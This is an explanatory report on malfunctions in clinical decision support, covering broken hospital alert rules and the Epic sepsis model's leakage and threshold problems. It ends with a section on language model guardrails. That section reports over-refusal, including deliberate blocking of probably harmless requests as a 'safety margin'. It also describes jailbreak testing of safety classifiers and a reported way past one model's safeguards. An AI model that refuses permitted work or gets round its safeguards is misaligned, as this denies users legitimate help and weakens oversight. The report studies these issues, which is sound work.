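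Most of the remaining cases originated outside the rule itself. Hospitals usually keep at least three copies of their record system, one for building rules, one for testing them and one for patient care. Rules broke when they were moved between copies, for instance when an analyst moved a rule but forgot the value set it depended on. Several organisations had to rebuild each rule by hand in every copy. Some also had a policy against testing in the live system, so they could not easily confirm that a rule worked there. Wright and colleagues had not expected so many cases of this kind.

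An alert can go stale even when no codes or software change. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mayo Clinic alert about isolation precautions for infected patients. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the organisation ended universal masking for COVID-19. A technical team found no logical error in the alert and no change to it. Hospital practice had changed, though the team also blamed the alert's design and the local culture.

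The table contains few clear parsing failures. They may be rare, or some may be easy to catch before release, since the 68 cases leave out most faults that hospitals corrected before a rule went live. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes a parsing failure that a team caught while preparing a trial. In the trial, a machine learning algorithm would sort patients into four groups, and an alert would appear when a doctor ordered saline for a patient in one of those groups. The team first ran the algorithm silently on 25 patients and repeated each calculation outside the record system. In four cases vital signs were missing, and the record system had filled in zeros and let the classification go ahead.

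An algorithm accepts zero as a valid number, even where no living patient could have that reading. The team added written rules that stop the evaluation when a vital sign is missing, and the next 25 cases all matched. This is a small hybrid safeguard in which written rules protect a learned model from bad input. A patient with a missing reading now gets no alert, though the team chose this deliberately.

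### When a rule breaks also matters

Of the 68 malfunctions, 37 were present from the day the rule went live. The other 31 began later, in rules that had worked. New codes and values can explain at most 16 of those 31, so at least 15 had some other cause. Software upgrades were probably the main other cause, since defects in the record system almost always appeared at an upgrade.

This limits what testing before release can catch. A hospital could have tested the amiodarone and lead reminders thoroughly in 2008, and both would have passed. A rule can break later, during work on the drug dictionary, the laboratory or a routine upgrade, when nobody is thinking about the rule.

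The pattern seems to have persisted with newer commercial software. *A Two-Phase Framework Leveraging User Feedback and Systemic Validation* (2025) followed a commercial system in 14 Canadian acute care facilities for two years and found seven types of malfunction, which became more common while hospitals were installing or upgrading their record systems. The overall malfunction rate was below 2%, but a low rate can include serious individual failures. At Brigham and Women's, the amiodarone and lead reminders were two of 201 active alerts, or 1%.

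### Silent failures

The two faults that suppressed reminders at Brigham and Women's each lasted more than two years, and one of them, the amiodarone fault, lasted more than three. The two that produced extra reminders lasted a few days and 19 days. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the difference is fairly easy to explain. A doctor who sees a mammogram suggested in a baby's chart knows that something is wrong. When no reminder appears, the doctor can't tell whether the system failed or the patient didn't need one. Wright and colleagues compare this to the dog that did not bark, the vital clue in a Sherlock Holmes story.

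In the larger collection, 33 malfunctions caused alerts to appear when they should not have, and 18 kept alerts from appearing when they should have. In another 14, the alert appeared for the right patients but had the wrong text or the wrong suggested action. For example, one alert about sickle cell disease prompted doctors to confirm that the patient did not have gestational diabetes. The remaining three malfunctions slowed the record system down.

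The 18 silent failures are almost certainly an undercount. Users discovered 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and users seldom report an alert they never saw. Reviews of alert counts revealed 17, and override comments and testing revealed five each. Reviews of the data that rules depend on revealed another two, while the amiodarone demonstration and an investigation of a different fault revealed one each. If every hospital had reviewed its alert counts as carefully as the Boston team did, the share of silent failures would probably have been higher.

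People can fail to notice even when all alerts suddenly stop. One hospital sent its orders for scans to an external service that judged whether each scan was appropriate. A connection fault blocked the results for four days, and alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to none. Nobody complained, and the hospital found out only because it automatically monitored its alert counts. The amiodarone fault would have been harder to catch even with such monitoring, because the alert count never fell suddenly.

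The evidence that a rule has broken can be indirect, as the carbamazepine fault shows. A reminder to check blood levels covered several brands of the drug, but nobody had added a new one, Equetro. An analyst reviewing prescriptions noticed a sudden dip in those for an older brand, Tegretol-XR. Doctors had started prescribing Equetro instead for some patients, and the reminder no longer covered them.

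For the 2016 paper, Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, who are responsible for hospitals' clinical software. Only 29 replied through a professional mailing list, and those who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. Of the 29, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, compared with nine from ongoing tests and six from reports on alert performance. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very confident or not confident at all.

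User reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. At Brigham and Women's, users often knew about malfunctions that surprised the system's developers and the hospital's safety leaders.

### Eye drops and nasal sprays

A rule that doesn't account for a drug's route, meaning the way it enters the body, can fire when it shouldn't or fail to fire when it should. Wright and colleagues describe nine such malfunctions in their 2022 case series. The most common cause was a value set that identified drugs by ingredient and so grouped pills and injections with eye drops or creams that hardly reach the bloodstream.

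Several organisations had reminders to prescribe a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, to patients who had coronary artery disease or were about to have bypass surgery. Their value sets, the lists of drugs that counted as beta-blockers, included timolol, which glaucoma patients take as eye drops. A heart patient who used the drops therefore counted as already treated, and the reminder did not appear.

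Other rules produced false alarms. One recommended blood level checks for patients on cyclosporine eye drops, and another warned of heart rhythm problems from antibiotic eye drops. A third, meant to prevent overdoses of anaesthetic, went off for anaesthetic applied to the skin. Hospitals discovered all three through the comments doctors typed when they overrode the alerts, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" The stop-smoking reminder, which failed to appear for smokers who used a nasal spray for dry eyes, generated no comments because there was no alert to override. One of the researchers found that failure after happening to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checking the hospital's value sets.

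The same mistake affected software that never displayed an alert to a doctor. A tool that searched for older patients on several blood pressure drugs to recruit for a study picked up people who used minoxidil for hair loss. Minoxidil was originally a blood pressure pill, and the tool's developers had reused an existing list. At another organisation, a tool that prioritised people with weakened immune systems for COVID-19 vaccines did not distinguish steroid injections into a joint, which have little effect on immunity, from those that reach the whole body.

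An obvious repair, making every rule take account of the route, can also cause errors. One organisation's duplicate-drug warning ignored pairs given by different routes. This makes sense for the antifungal ketoconazole, which a patient can safely use as a shampoo and a tablet at the same time. But doctors also got no warning when they prescribed an injectable anticoagulant to a patient already taking an oral one, which is likely to be a mistake. Wright and colleagues conclude that hospitals should configure this for each drug, not through one setting for the whole record system.

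Most of these were specification gaps. The rule writers meant drugs that act on the whole body but listed ingredients. The stop-smoking rule is harder to classify. Its ingredient, varenicline, was available only as a pill until the nasal spray was approved in 2021, so the value set was correct when it was built and later became stale. But the route restriction had always been missing, which did no harm only while there was no other form of the drug to exclude. Some stale rules therefore had a specification gap from the start that had no effect until something changed. Rule writers can sometimes prevent this by stating what they mean even when the extra words make no difference yet, and the case series recommends considering this for route restrictions.

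### What the malfunctions cost

There is very little evidence on how much harm these malfunctions did. Thayer, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of rule-based clinical decision support malfunctions*, searched three databases in April 2022 and found 28 articles that described 130 malfunctions. Only 29 of the descriptions (22%) covered the potential impact on patient care. In their 2018 study, Wright and colleagues considered sorting their cases by clinical impact as well, but did not have enough data.

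*Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed decision support, notes that serious clinical lapses, some of which injured patients, have been attributed to the use of these systems. It distinguishes errors encouraged by a confusing screen from errors in the system's output, and only the latter would count as malfunctions here. To measure the harm from an alert that failed to fire, researchers would have to identify the patients who should have triggered it, find out which of them missed a test or treatment as a result, and establish what happened to them. Researchers have mostly counted missing alerts instead, which is much easier.

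Little has also been published on newer kinds of system. Thayer and colleagues found no reports of malfunctions in systems built on shared standards such as CDS Hooks, probably because few people had looked or because those who found faults did not publish them. The lack of reports does not show that these systems are reliable. They depend on connections between separate pieces of software, and such connections had already failed in older systems. The journal Applied Clinical Informatics has since invited papers for a special issue on decision support that failed, partly to encourage more reporting.

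The review did add organisational policy, hardware errors and data sources to the causes listed in 2018. The old causes still occur. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial*, published in October 2025, reports on a single alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. The alert offered pre-ticked orders, including a new drug or a higher dose, so a mistake in the rule could become a prescription with little effort from the doctor. The team found eight malfunctions while developing and running the alert, mostly from errors in design and building. They sorted the faults using the 2018 categories and traced them mainly through doctors' comments and a review of patients' charts. A trial team watches its alert far more closely than a hospital watches an ordinary one, so most alerts may have as many malfunctions, but fewer would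 probably be noticed.

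## Learned sepsis models behind hand-set alerts, 2018 to 2026

Most malfunctions in older decision support involved rules that people had written and could read. Since 2018, hundreds of American hospitals have also run sepsis alerts in which a learned model assesses the patient and people set little more than a threshold.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and that patients do better when treatment starts early. But the early signs of sepsis are common in people who don't have it. Older alerts relied on written rules, often the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). A patient meets these criteria with any two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a heart rate above 90, rapid breathing and an abnormal white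 cell count. Flu can easily cause two of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) note in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes and that learned models were beginning to replace the simple rules.

### A formula and a threshold

Epic Systems, whose record software had 42% of the American acute care market in 2024 according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact about the patient a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100:

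score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact from the record, such as a temperature or a drug order, and each b is its weight. The facts cover age and other personal details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. Epic fitted the weights to pooled records from three health care organisations rather than having doctors set them. It penalised large weights so that the formula would be less likely to pick up coincidences in the data.

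Fitting a model also requires a label, the answer it should learn to predict for each past patient. Epic took its label from billing codes, which hospitals use to charge for treatment.

In hospitals, the software recalculates every patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek quotes Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, as saying that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. The hospital sets the alert rule, such as "if the score is 6 or higher, alert". Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6.

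This rule has one condition and no list of drugs or tests, so it leaves little room for the gaps and outdated codes that broke earlier alerts. The model's label, inputs and weights now contain the medical choices that a rule writer would have made.

### Michigan's 38,455 hospitalisations

The first large independent test came three years after the release. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. With the threshold at 6, the totals were:

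| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis alert fired in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Its specificity was 83% and its PPV was 12%. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

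The model was less useful than its 843 correct alerts suggest, because doctors had usually acted without it. Only 183 of those alerts concerned patients who did not get antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. These patients were 7% of all 2,552 cases, not 7% of the cases that doctors had missed, as news reports said. The 1,709 cases that the model missed are also less alarming than they seem, because doctors quickly recognised and treated around two-thirds of them, according to Slashdot's *A hospital algorithm designed to predict a deadly condition misses most cases*, which quotes The Verge.

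### The dispute over thresholds and labels

Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Its spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that a threshold of 6 was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to "cast a wide net". A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms for doctors and nurses at the bedside.

A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but at 6 the model already missed 67% of sepsis cases, and raising the threshold could not have caught any of them. Lowering it would have found more sepsis but caused more false alarms. Changing the threshold would not have improved the AUROC of 0.63 either, because AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients.

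The difference in sepsis labels probably explains more of the gap between the two sets of results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Singh's view that Epic's analysis used a different definition of when sepsis begins, but was not wrong. Singh considered billing codes alone too imprecise. The Michigan team counted a case if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or had a diagnosis code plus two SIRS signs and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

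A billing code for sepsis shows that somebody diagnosed the illness and charged for treating it, but it is a poor guide to when the illness began and leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised. If researchers grade a model only on whether the final bill includes sepsis, they also credit it for high scores that appear after treatment has started.

People who train a sepsis model have to decide what counts as sepsis, just as people who encode a guideline have to decide what "poor control" means. The model's definition is harder to find afterwards, because a doctor who reads "alert at 6" sees no trace of it. The choice of definition also affects how well a model appears to perform. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one locally trained model on 198,494 patient encounters, using three common definitions: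 the international consensus (Sepsis-3), the American quality measure for severe sepsis, and the CDC's surveillance definition. Performance varied substantially and was best on Sepsis-3. When a hospital compares two products' published AUROCs, the difference may therefore come from how each study defined sepsis.

### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

Doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria. They order a blood culture to look for bacteria, a test for lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen), antibiotics or fluids. Each order goes into the record, and the first Epic model used antibiotics as an input.

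In a logistic regression, each input multiplies the odds of sepsis by some amount. If an antibiotic order multiplied them by 2.5, a patient's score of 3 would rise to about 7, and the software would warn of possible sepsis just after the doctor had begun to treat it. Researchers call this label leakage because an input reveals part of the answer.

Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of the four kinds of order came before the patient met the criteria. The team took each patient's highest score, but restricted which scores counted:

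| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Removing only the scores that followed a blood culture order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while removing only those that followed a fluid order barely changed it, to 0.61. Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect an infection, so the score may have been partly measuring their suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compared the score's accuracy before treatment to a coin toss.

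Part of the drop occurs simply because less information exists early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when the first treatment order appeared, and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, with no data on doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that 0.09 fall was due to having less data, then the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from its reliance on doctors' behaviour. The split is rough, since treatment also changes vital signs. Perhaps more damaging for the Epic model, a few basic measurements predicted sepsis almost as well as its full set of inputs before the criteria were met.

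The antibiotic orders were real and the software read them correctly, so leakage is not an input parsing failure, and nobody wrote a bad rule. A committee would surely have rejected a written rule that said "if the doctor has ordered antibiotics, warn the doctor about infection". The same logic was much harder to notice as one weight among many, although Epic said hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs.

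### Nine hospitals and a pandemic

A sepsis model fitted at three organisations may not work as well at others. *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, by Malcom, describes a comparison of nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

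A higher rate of sepsis does not lower an AUROC by itself, so the more likely reason is that hospitals with a lot of sepsis also treat very sick people who do not have it. Cancer treatment, for example, can cause fever and abnormal white cell counts without infection, so the formula is less able to distinguish these patients from sepsis cases.

COVID-19 then changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Nurses at Michigan reported more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital paused the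 alerts in April 2020.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been 14%, not 21%. The newly admitted patients must have scored higher, either because they were in greater danger or because the model misjudged them.

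In their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which Singh co-signed, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and blame the model, explaining that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They define dataset shift as a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it meets later. The alert counts can't confirm this explanation, because Wong, Cao and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct. Kamran and colleagues cite other work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. This evidence suggests that the model may have continued to rank patients about as well as before, while a score of 6 came to indicate a different risk of sepsis than it had in 2019.

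Either way, the model had gone out of date in a way that written rules rarely do. An analyst could repair the amiodarone reminder by adding the new code, but the sepsis model could be out of date even if every code was right, because the patients had changed. Learned models can also fail the way the reminder did. Finlayson and colleagues list new diagnosis codes, new laboratory tests and routine record system updates among the causes of dataset shift. Michigan found its problem within a month because nurses notice extra alerts much sooner than missing ones.

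### What the second version fixed

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covered 22 studies of five Epic tools, with 2.3 million patients in total. According to TechTarget, the pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic pointed out that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

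Epic began work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the critical Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The changes addressed most of the criticisms. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The new version replaces the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

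Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had first tuned the model to their own records. To make the systems comparable, the team worked out which threshold would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | AUROC before doctors first acted | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | PPV |
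|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The original model, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%. The new model was better at every site and threshold. It also lost little accuracy when the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so Epic seems to have removed most of the leakage. When the new model did flag a case before doctors acted, it typically did so between one and a half and seven hours earlier.

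The threshold is now the weak point, because hospitals using the same product need different settings. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of sepsis cases that Emory catches at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss far more cases even with the software working correctly. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a PPV of only 20%, because few of its patients had sepsis.

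Those PPVs also count each patient once, however many times the score passed the threshold. But a nurse has to judge at each alert whether the patient is about to get worse. Only 2% to 4% of the individual scores above the threshold came within four hours before sepsis, so staff would have to check between 24 and 69 of them to find one such case. A June 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, shows the same contrast. The new model had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, with six false alerts for each true one.

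Hospitals can reduce repeat alerts with another written rule, such as one that silences further alerts about a patient for eight hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that this would cut alerts substantially, but most of the remaining ones would still be wrong.

The alert also has a gap at the start of each visit. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because they are unreliable. The validation therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If a hospital follows Epic's advice, the alert can't help these patients in time, and counting them lowers the share of sepsis cases it catches at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. The loss may matter less than it seems, since a warning could have come at most an hour early and many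 of these patients were probably visibly ill. Even so, the policy suppresses alerts when information is missing, which is the opposite of failing closed.

The new figures may make the model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt doctors to do both, which can make the alert appear correct. The effect is probably small, because sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals adopted the new model, and they had already been using alerts from the old one.

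### Which part failed

The word "threshold" came up often in the arguments about these models, but most of the failures had other causes:

| Failure | Part responsible | Was a written rule at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Epic trained the first version to predict billing codes | Label | No |
| Doctors' own orders raised the score | Inputs | No |
| The score separated patients poorly, especially at hospitals with sicker patients | Learned model | No |
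| Alerts surged in spring 2020 | Learned model, and a threshold that nobody had adjusted | Partly |
| The right threshold differs widely between hospitals using the second version | Threshold | Only if a hospital copies another's number |
| The second version has no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count | Inputs | No, though a written policy decides what happens next |
| The same patient triggers alert after alert | Alert rule | Yes |

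Most of the first version's problems came from the billing-code label, the leak of doctors' suspicion into the score, and the poor ranking of patients. The written rule worked as intended in each case: the software compared the score with 6 and alerted as the hospital had instructed. Checking the rule more thoroughly, as the German team did with its intensive care indicators, would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the scores with patients' outcomes and with the times at which doctors acted exposed the faults.

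The choice of label resembles a specification gap, because the definition Epic gave the software differed from what Epic meant by sepsis. But an analyst can correct a drug list in an afternoon, whereas a new label requires retraining and retesting the model. Epic took more than a year to release its replacement model.

### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

None of this shows that hospitals should have kept the old rules. Wong, Currey and colleagues judge the second Epic model more accurate than SIRS and similar scores, but they rely on other published results and did not test the rules on their own patients. SIRS has practical advantages: a nurse can calculate it at the bedside, it doesn't use antibiotic orders as an input, and everyone can see why it triggered an alert.

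The aim of a sepsis alert is to reduce deaths, and accuracy is only a step towards that. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various kinds of alert systems and found that the risk of death was 19% lower where hospitals used them (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Admissions to intensive care did not clearly change. Hospitals that install an alert often train staff and revise their treatment plans at the same time, so the software may not have caused all of the reduction in deaths.

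Randomised trials deal with that problem, and the results of one favour a learned model. MetroHealth randomly assigned emergency patients to ordinary care, either alone or with a sepsis warning that appeared in the record and notified a pharmacist. The 598 patients in the analysis got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it, and those in the warning group spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the first Epic model did not shorten the time to antibiotics. Notifying a pharmacist may explain part of the difference, since it gave a second person at MetroHealth the chance to act on the alert.

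Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system from Duke University, also depends on people to filter its output. Nurses on a rapid response team monitor the scores and phone the emergency doctor about patients who seem to be at real risk, so the doctor gets a call instead of another pop-up. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that Sepsis Watch generally has higher published accuracy than the second version of Epic's model.

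A sepsis model's published accuracy often falls when researchers test it under realistic conditions on patients from elsewhere. *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance*, which covers 91 studies of sepsis models, found a median AUROC of 0.886 for predictions made six hours before sepsis began, and 0.783 when researchers used the whole stay and patients from elsewhere. A second measure, which rewards early warnings and penalises late or false ones, fell from 0.381 in developers' own data to −0.164 in outside data. A system that never alerts would normally score zero.

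One response is to let a model decline to answer. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a deep learning model that first checks whether a patient resembles those in its training data. If the record has too many gaps or the case is too unfamiliar, COMPOSER marks it "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. This could have helped in April 2020, although a hospital with many patients marked indeterminate would still have needed another way to find the ones with sepsis.

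Nobody has yet shown whether the second version of Epic's sepsis model saves lives, because the four-system study did not measure its effect on patients. Ninety-five health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using that version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first.

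## How written rules entered language model guardrails, 2022 to 2026

In a learned sepsis alert, people choose a definition of sepsis and a threshold, and the model learns the rest. People write much more of the safeguards for language models. Since 2022, developers have written rules about what a model may say or do and applied them in four places: the model's training, separate classifiers that check its conversations, scripts that steer a dialogue, and ordinary code that checks an action before it happens. Only the code can rule out an action completely.

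### Rules that shape the model

In 2022 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published Constitutional AI, a training method that used a list of principles in plain English, called a constitution. A model drafted a reply, criticised it using one of the principles and rewrote it, and the developers trained the model on the rewritten replies. A model then picked which of two replies better followed a principle, and those choices guided further training.

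OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, split a written policy into small statements that are true or false of a reply, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply is judgmental". A language model graded each statement, and a formula combined the grades into a score. OpenAI then trained its model to score higher.

Both methods use the written rules only during training, which leaves the model with a tendency to follow them. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that such training makes unsafe behaviour less likely but can't guarantee to prevent it. Both methods also lack an equivalent of MYCIN's WHY command, which showed a doctor the rule the system was using.

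### Classifiers trained from a written policy

A classifier is a separate model that scores text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first published version, which was meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its constitution lists both restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry.

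A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests generates example requests and replies covering both lists, and software multiplies these examples by translating and rephrasing them. Two classifiers are then trained on the examples and a stock of harmless text. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as it is generated. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the whole reply is to be harmful, and the software cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold.

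The permitted list is meant to limit over-refusal, the blocking or refusal of acceptable requests. Over-refusal is like a false alert in clinical decision support, except that the user usually can't dismiss it and carry on.

In an automated test, Claude refused 14% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier, stricter prototype. One reported attack looked like a complete success until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a deployment error that let the software keep sending text for a moment after the classifier flagged it. Hospital malfunctions have also come from faulty software around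 a component that worked correctly.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers from inside the main model, so its arithmetic resembles the formula behind the first Epic sepsis model. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already produced those numbers. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads the request and the reply together. False alarms at the first stage are tolerable even if frequent, because they only send the exchange to the second stage. In a silent trial, the full system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

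Cunningham and colleagues set their final thresholds by the refusal rate. In several experiments, they chose the score at which a classifier would flag 0.1% of conversations in a public collection. This fixes the burden on ordinary users in advance, and the number of missed attacks then depends on how good the classifier is. The study of Epic's second sepsis model at four hospital systems instead fixed the share of cases caught and then counted the false alarms.

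Even if a system flags very little traffic, most of its flags can be errors. If one exchange in 100,000 were dangerous, a system that flagged 0.05% of traffic would flag 50 exchanges for every dangerous one, so its PPV would be at most 2%.

The evidence on attacks is weaker than the hours of testing suggest. An intermediate design, in which one classifier checks requests and replies together, had two serious failures in 226,000 attack queries. The older pair of classifiers had 13 in 695,000, a rate that would produce about four failures in 226,000 queries, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

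### Rerouting to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it changed what happens after a classifier flags a request. If the flagged request is about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic released the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

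According to Anthropic, the rerouting affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Like override rates in hospitals, this figure depends heavily on the denominator. At launch the classifiers rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry, so the rate might have been much higher for biologists than for novelists. The figure can't be compared with the 0.05% in the earlier trial because it counts sessions, which can include many requests, and includes correct flags as well as false ones.

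Much of this over-refusal was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. This is a fail-closed policy, under which an ambiguous request is blocked unless it looks clearly safe. The developer and blogger paddo (2026) points out one drawback in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. In Anthropic's own results for the next version, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

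On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By June 30 the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could produce the results in the report, so the new classifier added false alarms to guard against a fairly low risk.

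The second repair reduced false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related rerouting fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had known that the original classifier blocked harmless questions and chose to release the model before working out the exceptions, so the classifier's breadth was not quite a specification gap. The announcement says the narrower classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but gives no figure for those it misses.

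Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two sets of safeguards, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic uses the same kind of switching on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models as a further restricted area for Fable 5 and 5.1. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a switch.

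### Dialogue rails and checks on tool calls

Companies that build products on someone else's model often want narrower rules of their own. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that the chip company Nvidia released in 2023, lets a developer write a script for each kind of request. For example, a script might have the chatbot decline a customer's request for legal advice and give a phone number. The developer supplies example messages for each kind of request, and a language model matches each new message to the kind it most resembles. The corresponding script then runs as written. Any guarantee covers only how the script runs, not whether the model picks the right one, which is why Hong and colleagues class the toolkit with safeguards that remain probabilistic.

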